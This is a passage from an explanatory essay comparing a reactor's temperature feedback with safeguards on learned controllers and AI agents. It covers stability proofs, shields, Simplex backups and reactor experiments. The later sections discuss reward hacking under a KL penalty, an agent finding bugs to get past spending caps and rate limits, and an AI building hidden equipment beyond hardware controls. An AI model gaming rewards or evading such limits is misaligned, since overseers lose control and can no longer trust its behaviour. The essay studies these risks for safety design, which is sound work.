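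More recent papers loosen the conditions or apply the method to other tasks. *Stability Constrained Voltage Control in Distribution Grids with Arbitrary Communication Infrastructure* (2025) requires voltage controllers to be monotone only as a group, which gives each one more freedom. Its evaluation uses operating data from the campus grid at the University of California, San Diego. *Learning-Augmented Primal-Dual Control Design for Secondary Frequency Regulation* (2026) trains monotone networks for the slower task of returning a grid to its normal frequency, again in simulation on the 39-point grid.

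*Passive iFIR filters for data-driven velocity control in robotics* (2026) relies on the rule that a passive controller connected to a passive robot is stable even if the engineer's model of the robot is inaccurate. The engineer therefore has to know that the robot is passive, but not its exact weight or friction.

The guarantee does constrain the controller, however. Changing the weights of a monotone network could make it perform badly but not make the grid unstable, while replacing the network with different software could do both. The proofs also assume that the controller responds to the plant's present output, so they do not cover delayed measurements. If a measurement arrives half a swing late, a controller designed to oppose the swing will push in the same direction.

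### Training only among stabilising controllers

Another method works for plants that are not passive, as long as they are stable or a simpler base controller stabilises them. The engineer gives the learned controller a model of the plant and lets it respond only to errors in the model's predictions.

In the first scalar example, let w be an outside disturbance, so that x′ = 0.8x + u + w. The controller's model predicts 0.8x + u, so subtracting the prediction from the measured x′ leaves exactly w. A neural network then receives w and chooses the next command. Because its commands don't affect w, the network is no longer part of a feedback loop. If the network is stable, its commands die away after a disturbance passes, and the plant then settles too.

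Engineers call this a Youla parametrisation, after Dante Youla, who helped develop it for linear systems in the 1970s. *Youla-REN* (Wang and Manchester, 2021) combined a nonlinear version with recurrent equilibrium networks (RENs), which are neural networks with memory. Their weights come from a formula that produces a stable network whatever numbers go into it, so ordinary training methods can adjust those numbers freely.

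*Neural System Level Synthesis* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2022) presents a similar construction that covers exactly the stabilising controllers for a given plant. Their *Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (2024) gives it the simpler form described above, which they call performance boosting. They prove that every stable network gives a stable combined system, and that for every controller that keeps the plant stable there is a stable network that reproduces it. In practice the search is a little narrower, because nobody has shown that RENs can approximate every network the theorem allows.

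Furieri and colleagues tested the method on two simulated vehicles that had to reach their targets without hitting each other or two obstacles. The base controller brought both vehicles to their targets but did not avoid collisions, while the trained controller did both. When the researchers stopped training a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through, the vehicles took poorer routes but still settled at their targets.

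The construction also makes stability independent of the training objective, which can matter more than the ability to stop training early. In *React to Surprises*, Barbara, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a controller with an objective that penalized only actuator use. That objective rewards doing nothing, which would have left this plant unstable. The Youla-type controller reduced the penalty well below the base controller's while keeping the plant stable, because training could only choose among stabilizing controllers.

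In another experiment, Barbara and colleagues used a classic control problem in which the best controller lies very close to unstable ones. They trained some RENs to respond to surprises and others to respond directly to measurements. Both kinds worked alongside a base controller. The RENs that responded directly to measurements had no stability guarantee, and some looked stable throughout the 100-second training runs but became unstable in longer tests. The RENs that responded to surprises stayed stable.

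A benchmark in *Characterizing all locally exponentially stabilizing controllers as a linear feedback* (2026) shows a similar difference during training. It compared three kinds of controller, each with about 7,300 adjustable parameters and the same linear base controller. The Youla-type controller learned fastest. An ordinary network failed to train from one of its random starting points because the system became unstable. A network with memory eventually did about as well as the Youla-type controller but had no guarantee of stability.

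*Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) argues that building stability in through structural constraints limits how well a controller can perform. It proposes training a neural controller together with a Lyapunov function like V above, then verifying the pair for the whole operating region. The objection applies more strongly to monotone controllers than to the Youla type, which excludes no stabilising controller if the model is exact. Checking afterwards gives no protection during training, when the network may be unstable. Cui and colleagues add that such checks become difficult for large plants, and that a learned Lyapunov function usually covers only one resting state.

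### What happens when the model is wrong

The network is outside the feedback loop only if the model is perfect. *Context-Enriched Performance Boosting via Operator Decomposition* (2026), which builds on the method, states the same condition. Suppose the true plant is x′ = 0.8x + u but the controller's model is x′ = 0.7x + u. The next state then differs from the controller's prediction by 0.1x even if there is no disturbance. The controller's commands affect x, so some of their effect returns as an apparent disturbance, which closes the loop again.

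The small-gain theorem says that a loop like this is stable if signals shrink each time they go round it. A system's gain is the largest factor by which it can enlarge a signal, taken over the signal's whole length. Furieri and colleagues use the theorem to show that the system stays stable if

network gain < 1 / [error gain × (plant gain + 1)]

The plant in the example has a gain of 5, the sum found earlier, and the model's error has a gain of 0.1. The network's gain must therefore be below 1/(0.1 × 6), or about 1.67. This limit is moderately cautious. If the network just multiplies each surprise by a constant, the system stops settling when that constant reaches 2.

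The model greatly raises the limit on the network's gain. If the network received x directly instead of the surprises, the ordinary small-gain theorem would limit its gain to 1/5. With the imperfect model, the limit is more than eight times as high. Halving the model's error doubles the limit to about 3.3, and with no error any finite gain is allowed.

An engineer can build a gain limit into a REN the same way they build in stability. Quantifying the model's error is harder, and Furieri and colleagues call it a "cumbersome task" for nonlinear plants. In their vehicle test, they changed the true masses by 10 percent in either direction without changing the model. The vehicles still settled, but the researchers did not calculate whether the condition held. An engineer would also need the error to stay below its limit as the plant aged.

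Barbara and colleagues tested a wider range of errors on a simulated cart balancing a 10-metre pole. The base controller's design assumed a 0.2-kilogram pole, but the true mass could be anywhere from 0.14 to 0.35 kilograms. A Youla-type controller with a suitable gain limit stayed stable over the whole range and performed nearly as well as the best controller of its kind. A popular type of network with memory, added to the same base controller, worked well for heavier poles. With light poles it behaved almost identically during runs of the length used in training, but became unstable when the runs continued past that length.

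Another problem arises when the sensors cannot measure the plant's whole state, because the controller then has to estimate the rest. In a nonlinear plant, the error in that estimate can depend on the controller's own commands as well as on disturbances. Barbara and colleagues give an example in which two runs receive the same constant disturbance but start from different states, and never converge to each other. Both runs stay bounded, because the disturbance limits the size of the prediction errors whatever the network does. The construction therefore still keeps the plant's state bounded, but it no longer ensures that the effect of the starting state fades.

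Stein's warning applies again when a base controller stabilises the plant. Suppose a base controller adds −0.4x to the command of the unstable plant, x′ = 1.2x + u. In theory, the plant becomes x′ = 0.8x plus whatever the learned controller adds, and if that is a constant 0.15, x settles at 0.75. But the actuator can deliver only 0.1 in total, and from zero the plant passes 0.5 on the sixth step and never returns. Stabilising an unstable plant with a base controller does not give it the unconditional protection of a stable one, because the base and learned controllers share the same limited actuator.

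### Stable does not mean safe

A plant can stay bounded and still do harm. In the first example, the limit of 0.5 does not protect equipment that breaks at 0.3. The engineer could lower the limit to 0.3 by reducing the actuator's authority from 0.1 to 0.06, or make the plant correct itself more strongly. TRIGA's designers did both by limiting the core's reserve of reactivity and choosing a fast-acting fuel.

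The vehicle experiments show more clearly that a controller can be stable by design and still break a rule. Furieri and colleagues added a rule that neither vehicle should go more than 0.1 beyond its target in one direction. Their stable controller broke it 67.49 percent of the time, averaged over 100 runs. They then retrained the controller, which remained stable by design, with a penalty for approaching the forbidden area too quickly. This reduced the figure to 5.43 percent.

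The way the researchers wrote the penalty may explain some of those violations. It added up the two vehicles' distances from the forbidden area, so one vehicle could cross the line without penalty if the other was far enough behind the line. More generally, a penalty discourages violations but does not rule them out. Furieri and colleagues say that building such a limit into the controller, as they do with stability, remains an open challenge.

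*Stability-Constrained Imitation Learning for Performance-Guaranteed Neural Feedback Frequency Control in Microgrids* (2026) treats stability and safety limits as separate requirements. It trains a network, under constraints that guarantee stability, to copy an optimal controller that is too slow to use in real time. The network must also keep the frequency of a small grid within set safety limits. Tests on a standard model of a 33-point grid, adapted to run on diesel and wind, support the claim that it stays within those limits.

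### Filters that watch and intervene

Engineers can also let the learned controller propose any command and have another part check it. This is engineered safety, like a scram system, and it relies on that added part. But it can keep the plant within a chosen safe range, rather than just within some range, and it can protect an unstable plant.

A shield is a program that predicts where each proposed command would lead and replaces any that could lead to a forbidden state. Suppose the unstable plant, x′ = 1.2x + u, must stay within 0.4 of zero. If x is 0.4, the shield must keep u at −0.08 or lower, which the actuator can manage. A suitable command exists everywhere in the safe range, so the shield can keep the plant there with any controller attached. If the safe range extended to 0.6, some states in it would have no suitable command, and a shield that checked only one step ahead could let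 the plant reach a state from which it could not recover.

Control barrier functions make the check more gradual. The engineer chooses a function h that is zero at the edge of the safe range and positive inside it. In the form that Furieri and colleagues give, each command must satisfy

h(x′) ≥ (1 − γ)h(x)

where γ is a number between 0 and 1, unrelated to the γ in Sontag's definition. The plant may use up only a fraction γ of its remaining margin at each step. In the example, let h be 0.4 − |x| and γ be 0.5. At x = 0.3 the margin is 0.1, so x′ may be at most 0.35 and u at most −0.01. The filter therefore starts to act before the plant reaches the edge. With γ = 1 it would allow any command up to 0.04, as the simple shield does.

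Engineers can use the same condition to verify a controller before it runs, or use it as a penalty in training, as Furieri and colleagues did. They point out that such training also helps a filter, because the controller seldom approaches the edge and so rarely needs correcting. The corrections usually reduce performance somewhat.

Instead of correcting individual commands, the Simplex architecture runs a simple, well-tested backup controller beside the learned one. A switch hands control to the backup when the plant nears the edge of the region from which it can recover. For the unstable example, the backup could use the rule u = −0.4x, up to the actuator's limit. The switch would have to act while x was still certain to be within 0.5 on the next step.

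The X-29 had a similar safeguard, but it protected against computer faults, not a learned controller. Stein describes three digital channels that checked one another and three analogue backup channels with very basic control laws. He warns that comparing channels cannot reveal a design error they all share, which is one reason for making the backups different. The Gripen prototype also had three analogue backup channels, but they did not prevent its crash, apparently because the hardware had not failed.

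| Method | Requirements for the learned controller | Requirements for the plant | What enforces the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited actuators | None | Stable under every command the actuators can deliver | The actuators' physical limits |
| Passive plant | Must always oppose the deviation | Passive, with prompt measurements | The network's structure |
| Youla-type construction | Must be stable and respond only to surprises, with limited gain if the model is wrong | Stable, or stabilised by a base controller | The network's structure, the model and any base controller |
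| Shield or barrier-function filter | None | Predictable, with a safe command always available | Sensors, a model and a program that can override commands |
| Simplex | None | Recoverable by the backup from a known region | Sensors, a switch and the backup controller |

The first method counts as inherent safety in the table only if the limit is physical. A motor's top speed limits any controller. If software caps the command at 0.1, a bug or an intruder can remove the cap, and then the proof no longer applies.

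Filters need accurate measurements as well as working software. Suppose the unstable plant is at 0.4 but its sensor reads 0.3. The shield calculates that any command up to 0.04 is safe. If the controller sends 0.04, the plant moves to 0.52, and no later command can bring it back. Low readings probably also kept the ARE's high-temperature scram from acting in experiment H-8. The stable plant, x′ = 0.8x + u, would stay within 0.5 even if its sensor failed completely.

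## What have learned controllers done on reactors so far?

In July 2026 a learned controller helped adjust the power of a real research reactor through an extra rod that could change the reactor's reactivity only slightly. In simulations of much larger reactors, learned controllers have followed changing loads, sometimes more accurately than conventional ones. None of the studies below connected a bad learned controller to a reactor, real or simulated, to see whether temperature feedback would contain it. In the closest test, a simulation, researchers deliberately broke a learned add-on, and a conventional controller kept the plant stable.

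### An extra rod at Purdue

*Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (Idaho National Laboratory, 2026) describes a demonstration on PUR-1, a small reactor in a pool of water at Purdue University in Indiana. A team in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod and sent them to the reactor over a cloud-based link. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a model trained by reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. The system smoothed out small fluctuations and held the power steady without anyone on site moving a rod by hand. The announcement includes no power range or tracking error, so readers cannot judge from it how well the learned model performed.

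*The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes the auxiliary rod as a sealed plastic container of indium foils on an aluminium arm, which a motor moves in and out of the pool. The rod changes reactivity slightly by pushing water aside. PUR-1's three ordinary control rods belong to a separate control system, which sends data out through a one-way link and accepts no commands back. A learned controller can therefore receive data from the whole reactor but move only the auxiliary rod.

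The "digital twin" is a set of computer models updated with live measurements from the reactor. Theos and colleagues compared its predicted power with the measured power while operators twice raised the reactor's power from zero to 10 percent, then to 65 percent, and brought it back to zero. The average difference of 9.2 percent is the error in the twin's predictions, not a controller's error in holding a target.

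Temperature feedback could have done very little in this demonstration. Townsend (2017), in *PUR-1 Digital I&C*, gives the reactor's licensed power as 12 kilowatts, about 1/200 of the ARE's highest sustained power. In an experiment cited by Theos and colleagues, the water near the surface of the pool warmed by only 0.2°C an hour. If PUR-1's temperature coefficient were as strong as the ARE's, five hours of warming at that rate would remove about 0.011 percent of reactivity, or one and a half cents. The real effect is probably larger, because the core warms more than the surface of the pool. Even so, PUR-1 runs much as the ARE did at very low power, when the rods set the output.

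The auxiliary rod's small effect on reactivity limited how fast a bad command could raise the power. If a controller used such a rod to add ten cents of reactivity and left it there, the power would grow by a factor of 2.7 about every 80 seconds, based on the delayed-neutron figures that Theos and colleagues give for PUR-1. That leaves plenty of time for the engineered safety system to scram the reactor, but without a scram or noticeable warming, the power would keep growing.

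In a large enough runaway, the core would warm enough for feedback to matter, but by then the power would be far above the licensed limit. The fuel has a wide temperature margin, since Purdue University relies on keeping it below 530°C and the pool is close to room temperature.

An incident at PUR-1 in 2021 shows why a learned controller would need more than a good policy. After recalibrating the power instruments, an operator ran the reactor at an indicated 8.5 kilowatts and noticed that the water was warming too quickly. The operators shut the reactor down, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) *Event Notification Report for February 28, 2021* (2021) lists the event as operation above the power limit. The fuel never reached its safety limit. The extra heat helped by alerting the operator rather than by acting as feedback on the chain reaction. A controller that had learned to hold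 the indicated power would have held the wrong power, much as the servo did at HTRE-3.

The auxiliary rod's ultrasonic position sensor picked up reflections from nearby objects, so Theos and colleagues had to move the sensor and filter its readings.

Purdue's researchers have also built a software filter. In slides for a programme review, Chatzidakis (2026), PUR-1's associate director, describes how it works. Rules first narrow the list of possible actions, then a neural network predicts the result of each one. A scoring program ranks the actions, and the system discards any that would break a safety constraint. The team tested the system by adding noise and a false bias to the sensor signals, but these tests did not alter the policy that chooses the actions.

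### Turning the drums of a microreactor

In *Nuclear Microreactor Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Tunkle, Abdulraheem and colleagues simulated a reactor with much stronger temperature feedback, the Holos-Quad. This 22-megawatt design has graphite blocks and helium cooling. Operators would control it by turning eight drums around the core, each with a neutron absorber on one side. In the model, warming both the fuel and the graphite by 1°C reduces reactivity by about 6.6 × 10⁻⁵.

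The researchers trained a neural network to turn all eight drums together. Every second it received a reward of 2 minus the error in power, measured in percent of full power. Training used a single 200-second pattern, in which the target power fell from 100 percent to 55 and rose again to 80. The researchers compared the network with a PID controller tuned on the same pattern. PID controllers, the standard industrial type, respond to the present error, its accumulated total and its rate of change. The researchers also trained a version in which eight copies of one network each turned a single drum.

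| Test | PID controller | One network for all drums | One network copy per drum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 seconds, steep ramps | 0.37 | 0.15 | 0.39 |
| 200 seconds, down to 30% power | 0.60 | 0.23 | 0.46 |
| 20,000 seconds | 0.0064 | 0.26 | 0.19 |

The figures are average errors in percent of full power. The single network had the lowest error in the short tests, but over five and a half hours the PID controller was about 40 times as accurate. Xenon builds up and decays on that timescale, and the network's training had not included this. The network corrected only partly for the xenon, leaving a small, persistent error.

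Tunkle and colleagues added random noise to the measured power, with a standard deviation of up to 5 percent of full power, and ran each noise level 50 times. As the noise grew, both kinds of learned controller kept closer to the target than the PID controller and moved the drums less. But the PID controller received the raw signal, and one of its terms responds to how fast the gap between measured and target power is changing, which noise exaggerates. Engineers would normally filter the signal first, as the researchers acknowledge, so the learned controllers' advantage might shrink in practice.

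The model's figures also give a rough estimate of how much a bad controller could heat the core. Tunkle and colleagues give a maximum drum reactivity of 0.511 percent but do not make clear whether this is for one drum or all eight. By the u/|α| rule, and ignoring xenon, turning all the drums fully outwards could warm the core by at most 78°C once its temperature settled if the figure covers all eight, or about 620°C if it is for each drum. The fuel starts at about 560°C, so even the larger rise would leave its average temperature below the HTTR's 1,600°C design limit for a similar kind of fuel. This assumes the coefficients hold over such a wide range, and the hottest fuel would be above the average.

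Power is less well protected than in the ARE. The drums are the model's only control, so the cooling can't be adjusted separately. A hotter core therefore passes more heat to the helium, and the drums can make lasting changes to power as well as temperature.

The simulation capped the commanded drum speed at half a degree per second, which was not a physical limit of the motors. At that speed the drums would add at most about 0.002 or 0.018 percent of reactivity per second, depending on how the drum figure is read. The core would have to warm by 0.3 or 2.7°C per second, respectively, for its temperature feedback to cancel the added reactivity.

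Two of the controllers in the study performed badly, though none was designed to. One network controlled all eight drums separately and had no incentive to move them evenly. In the long test it turned some drums against others until many were stuck at the ends of their range, and its average error was 2.2 percent. Another network was penalized for uneven movement but did not learn to move the drums evenly. Its long run lasted only about 26 minutes, judging from its total error divided by its average error. Tunkle and colleagues stopped any run in which the power passed 110 percent, which is probably why this one ended. Letting it continue would have directly tested whether the feedback could contain a failed policy.

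The researchers also tested the eight-copy version with one randomly chosen drum stuck, and it moved the other seven further and kept following the load. However, the model treats the core as a single point, so opposing drum movements cancel out. In a real core they would push the power towards one side, and feedback on the total power might not correct that. The researchers also did not study accidents above one dollar of reactivity.

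### Keeping the power in the right place

*Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (Beja-Battais, Grossetête and Vayatis, 2026) deals mainly with how power is distributed in the core. The researchers simulated a pressurised-water reactor, the most common kind of power reactor, as it followed changes in electricity demand. Operators of these reactors adjust reactivity slowly by adding boron, a neutron absorber, to the cooling water or by diluting the boron already there. They must also keep the axial offset, which measures the power imbalance between the top and bottom halves of the core, within five percentage points of a reference value.

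An existing controller does this by optimisation. At each step it simulates the next half-hour, searches for the best boron commands and checks them against the limit. It needs about six minutes of computing for 48 hours of operation. The researchers used behaviour cloning to train neural networks to copy its choices, first on about 80,000 examples and then in further practice runs. A network could complete the same 48 hours in 20 seconds, nearly all of it spent simulating the reactor.

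In 1,000 test runs for each version, the networks acting alone broke the axial-offset limit in 2.2 to 7.8 percent of runs. In one failure, the offset passed the limit when power demand, which had been rising, suddenly began to fall. Networks that copied the optimiser about equally well differed by up to six percentage points in how often they stayed within the limit. Average accuracy was therefore a poor guide to safety, even among controllers trained on the same reactor.

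The simulated reactor had feedback. Its reactivity depended on all the plant's state variables, and the control rods responded automatically to the temperature of the cooling water. These effects help match the total power to the turbine's demand, but they did not keep the power distribution within its limit.

Beja-Battais and colleagues recommend using the network only to give the optimiser a first guess. The optimiser searches from there and makes the final choice. In this arrangement, between 99.6 and 100 percent of runs stayed within the limit, and computing time fell by about 15 percent. The network has almost no authority here, because a bad guess should probably do little more than slow the search. But the researchers didn't try deliberately bad guesses, and their optimiser stops after 30 attempts at improvement, so a sufficiently bad guess might leave it without an acceptable answer.

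### A language model that moves rods

In *Agentic Physical AI Toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems*, Lee, Roy and colleagues (2025) used a small language model with 360 million parameters to control a reactor's power. The model took the present and desired power as text and output six numbers that set the positions, timing and speeds of two groups of control rods. The researchers ran each command in a simulator of a pressurised-water reactor and checked whether the power ended up near its target.

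More training data made the model much more accurate. With 1,000 examples, it came within 1 percent of the target in 6 percent of the 2,000 test runs, and with 100,000 examples it did so in 92 percent. The average error fell from about 10 percent to 0.6 percent. The model's commands usually moved only one group of rods, although many of its training examples moved both.

Lee and colleagues describe these tests as closed-loop, meaning that a simulator executed the model's command. In control engineering, the term also requires the controller to keep measuring the result and correcting it. Their model gave one command and could not revise it, which makes its accuracy more impressive in one way. But the tests leave out the situation in which learned controllers most often become unstable, where each command affects the next measurement.

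The simulator modeled heat flow, which temperature feedback depends on. It also ran some very poor policies by accident. When the researchers skipped the first stage of training, the model almost never succeeded and its average error exceeded 100 percent. They kept only the power each run achieved and some other details, not the fuel temperatures, so their results can't show whether feedback would have protected the fuel from the worst commands. They state that the work does not address abnormal operation or faulty sensors.

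Two other projects have put learned controllers on simulated reactors whose physics would make such a test worthwhile. The University of New Mexico (2026) used reinforcement learning to control a digital twin of a sodium-cooled microreactor. The university calls the reactor "walk-away safe", and its coolant circulates without pumps. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (2025) gives a learned supervisor control over the power of a salt-cooled reactor and the maintenance of its pumps. A supervisor that sets the power has the same kind of influence on the reactor as the ARE's blower had, and a negative temperature coefficient does not restrain that influence.

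### Breaking the learned part on purpose

Idaho National Laboratory's researchers came closest to testing a bad controller in *A Reinforcement Learning Approach to Augment Conventional PID Control* (2025). They kept a simulated plant's PID controller and trained a network to add a correction to its output. They wanted to hold the steam generator's outlet temperature while the plant changed its power quickly, by 9 to 15 percent a minute.

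They then made the learned part fail in two ways. The system still performed well when the learned part's signal disappeared, but temperature control was noticeably worse when the signal stuck at one value. In both cases the PID controller kept the plant stable and eventually brought it back to a steady state.

A stuck signal is harder to handle than a missing one because the PID controller has to counteract it, but it is still a mild failure. A PID controller can cancel a constant push through its accumulated-error term, whereas a signal that switched direction in time with the plant's swings could do more damage. The researchers credit the PID controller with the plant's stability, so the result supports keeping a conventional controller in charge more than it supports relying on the reactor's feedback.

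### Dong's proofs for gas-cooled reactors

Zhe Dong, a reactor-control researcher at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has studied both built-in stability and learned control in modular high-temperature gas-cooled reactors, the type that includes the HTR-PM. He first proved that a mathematical model of such a reactor is self-stable, meaning that its negative temperature feedback returns it to its steady state without a controller. The proof uses a quantity he calls shifted ectropy, which serves the same purpose as H in the simple reactor model.

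In *An Artificial Neural Network Compensated Output Feedback Power-Level Control for Modular High Temperature Gas-Cooled Reactors* (2014), Dong proved that a simple regulator, responding to an error and its rate of change, makes the reactor model settle at its target. He then added a neural network to compensate for errors in the reactor's assumed properties. With the network included, the reactor's state is guaranteed to stay bounded but not to settle exactly at the target. Dong tested the combination in simulation.

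The simple model shows why such a combination can work, although Dong's own model and regulator are more detailed. Suppose the regulator sets the reactivity to −k(P − Q), so that it pushes against any difference between power and load. The network adds its own reactivity v, which can never exceed V in either direction. Then

dH/dt = [−k(P − Q)² + v(P − Q) − |α|hθ²]/(ΛC)

Only the middle term can increase H. Once the power differs from the load by more than V/k, the regulator's term is larger, and H falls whatever the network does. For example, if the regulator removes 0.1 percent of reactivity for each megawatt of excess power and the network can add at most 0.02 percent, H can grow only while the power is within 0.2 megawatts of the load.

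The plant's own feedback limits the temperature in a similar way. With the ARE's overall coefficient and its extra cooling of 4.4 kilowatts per °F, H can grow only while the fuel is within about 6°F of its normal temperature. The reactor can overshoot both ranges, but H falls whenever the reactor is outside either one, so the swings cannot keep growing. This holds for any network, trained or not, as long as V is a real limit and the regulator works.

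Dong's result is the closest published case to a reactor whose physics bounds a learned controller, but the bound also depends on the regulator, which needs accurate measurements and enough authority to outweigh the network. If the network replaced the regulator, k would be zero, and only the reactor's damping would oppose a controller that pushed in time with the reactor's oscillations.

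## Does anything in an AI system work like the temperature coefficient?

Nothing in today's general AI systems does everything the temperature coefficient did for the ARE. Physical limits on what a system can reach, or how much it can compute, come closest because they hold regardless of what the system has learned. But they restrict harmless and harmful activity alike. Other proposals aim more directly at preventing harm, but each depends on successful training, a good estimate of harm, or an added part that checks what the system does.

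The learned controllers described so far each worked on one kind of machine. A language model can also work as an agent. A program gives the model a task, carries out the commands the model writes, such as running code or sending an email, and returns the results so the model can choose its next step. The plant is then everything those commands can affect, including the people who read the emails.

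Three questions test how closely a limit on such an agent resembles the temperature coefficient:

1. Does the limit lie outside the trained model? The ARE's fuel expanded in the same way whoever moved the rods. A comparable limit would hold even if someone replaced the model with a hostile one.
2. Does it act on the harmful quantity itself? The fuel's actual temperature changed the reactivity, even when the thermocouples read too low.
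3. Does it act faster than the system can do harm? In experiment H-8, the warming fuel cancelled most of the added reactivity while the rod was still moving.

Some limits exist only in a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These limits are trained dispositions, or learned behavioral tendencies, and more training or an unfamiliar situation can change them. They are neither inherent nor engineered, because no physical law or separate part enforces them.

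| Candidate | How it would limit an AI system | Kind of limit |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on authority | Withhold access, money or computing power | Inherent if physical, engineered if software |
| Drift penalty | Penalise the model during training for departing from an earlier version | Trained disposition |
| Quantilizer | Choose at random from the best few of a trusted source's options | Engineered |
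| Homeostatic goal | Aim for a target level, so that too much is as bad as too little | Trained disposition |
| Proof-based design | Allow only outputs that pass a mathematical check | Engineered |

### Limits on authority

An agent's operators can give it passwords to only some systems, cap its spending, limit how many actions it takes in an hour, or run it on a fixed number of chips. The ARE's rods had similar limits. A spending cap works like the rods' total reactivity, and a limit on actions per hour works like the speed of the rod motors.

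Suppose an agent can make at most ten payments an hour, each of $50 or less, and a person checks the account every eight hours. The agent can lose at most $4,000 between checks, even if someone has trained it to steal. But nothing slows the losses as they grow, in the way that the fuel's expansion counteracted a rise in the reactor's power. Without the checks, the losses could keep growing by up to $500 an hour. A prepaid account holding $1,000 would limit them to $1,000 even if nobody checked it.

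Some of these limits are inherent. A computer with no network connection can't send an email, and a chip can do only so many calculations a second. Passwords, spending caps and most rate limits are engineered, because software has to detect and block forbidden requests. An agent that is good at finding bugs might get past these engineered limits.

The physicist Max Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro want to build more of these limits into hardware. Their examples, quoted in a comment on Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, include AI chips that provably work only in certain places or for a limited time, or that an operator can slow down remotely. In a reply to Dickson on the forum LessWrong, Omohundro says provably protected hardware would allow "hard controls" on how much computing power AI systems have and whether they can copy themselves.

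Limits on authority work by counting actions, but a permitted action can still do damage. A commenter in the same discussion imagines a program that sends only normal requests to other people's databases, but in a sequence that triggers an unknown bug in one of them. To rule this out in advance, the limit's designer would have to know every weakness in every system the program could reach. Cutting off all outside access would prevent the problem but make most agents useless. Another commenter objects that an AI system could build its own equipment somewhere hidden, beyond the reach of any protected hardware. Omohundro agrees that this problem is "potentially huge".

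Withholding a password stops an action before it happens, however fast the AI works. A rate limit only gives people time to respond, and they now need more of it. *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann's May 2026 plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), says that AI agents can produce more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months, and that our ability to verify that software has not kept pace. Even if an AI is allowed to work only briefly, it can therefore produce more than anyone could review before the work causes harm.

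*Cultivating Machine Intelligence* (2026) goes further and proposes "alignment through physics". Designers would let many small units evolve in an artificial environment whose rules limit what any of them can do, instead of training one model to earn a reward. The paper argues that the units can't exploit a human-written reward if there isn't one. It accepts that designers could no longer specify behaviour directly and would have to design the environment carefully.

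The proposal is speculative, and its argument that the units would not develop hidden goals covers only the early stages of their evolution. Evolution also favours whatever survives and spreads, which could act like an objective that nobody chose. Still, the environment's rules would lie outside the units, an advantage that most training methods lack.

### Penalties for drifting from a reference model

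Developers often train language models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge a model's answers, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Because the scores are never exactly right, it can also learn to write bad answers that score highly.

To discourage this, developers penalise the model for moving away from a reference model, usually the version from before this stage of training. Training then tries to maximise

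average score − β × KL

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If Q(x) is the reference model's probability of giving answer x and P(x) is the new model's, KL is the sum of P(x) log[P(x)/Q(x)] over all possible answers. It is zero if the two models are identical.

Like the temperature coefficient, the penalty opposes movement away from a starting point. Whether this protects against bad answers depends on the reward model's errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the score as an answer's true value plus an error. In the best case, the errors are independent of the true value and light-tailed, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Kwa and colleagues prove that gradually weakening the penalty then improves the answers without limit, provided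 the true value has no upper limit.

If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous ones are less rare than under a bell curve, a model can get an arbitrarily high average score while KL stays close to zero. Suppose the chance of an error larger than t is 1/t³. The reference model then has a 1 in 10¹⁸ chance of giving an answer with an error above one million. A new model could raise that chance to 1 in 100,000 and keep its other answers in the same proportions. Its average score would rise by at least 10, but KL would be only about 0.0003. If the errors instead followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL would allow a rise of at most about 0.024.

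KL stays so small because it multiplies the logarithm of the change in an answer's probability by how often the model gives that answer. The faulty answers have become ten trillion times as likely, but the natural logarithm of ten trillion is only about 30, and the model gives such an answer once in 100,000 tries. The penalty depends on the distance from the reference model, which in this case is a very poor measure of the harm.

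Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. When one of them scored 16,000 passages written by a chat model, the scores roughly followed a bell curve. They also searched for strings of text with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring string in 1 percent of answers would have raised the average score by less than 0.03, with a KL divergence of about 13. These results are reassuring, but light-tailed scores only suggest that the errors are light-tailed too. The researchers also doubt that real errors are independent of an answer's value. They conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has.

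Even where the penalty works, it acts only during training. After release, nothing pulls the model back towards the reference, so any restraint it shows is a disposition it learned in training.

More recent methods try to penalize harm itself. *Safety as a Budget* (2026) trains a model that answers questions about images, setting one limit on how often the model gives useful help with harmful requests and another on how often it refuses harmless ones. When the model exceeds a limit during training, the corresponding penalty grows. This is negative feedback on harm, but it relies on a scoring program to estimate the harm, so the penalty will not respond to a new kind of harmful answer if the program misses it.

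*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that keeps adjusting its penalty between episodes, or attempts at a task. The penalty makes an action less likely the more harm a network predicts from it, and the system never weakens the penalty after an episode that goes over the budget. The paper proves that, for a fixed history, strengthening the penalty never raises the average predicted harm. It also states that this does not guarantee staying within the budget, partly because the network predicts only the harm from the next step. HTRE-3's servo had a similar weakness because it followed a faulty detector reading.

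### Choosing at random from the best few

A quantilizer limits how much more likely any harmful action can become. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety research group, which introduced it in *New paper* (2015). Taylor started from a system that always picks the highest-scoring action. If such a system traded stocks and were scored only on the money it made, it might cause a market crash, because the damage would not count against its score.

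A quantilizer starts from a source of actions that people trust, such as the trades of careful human traders. It ranks those actions by score and picks at random from the top fraction, q. If q is 0.01, it picks from the best 1 percent. Each of those actions becomes 100 times as likely as it was in the original source, and the quantilizer never takes the rest.

No action can therefore become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the reference source. If P(a) is the quantilizer's probability of taking action a, Q(a) is the reference source's, and c(a) is the harm, which can't be negative, then

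Σ P(a)c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ Q(a)c(a)

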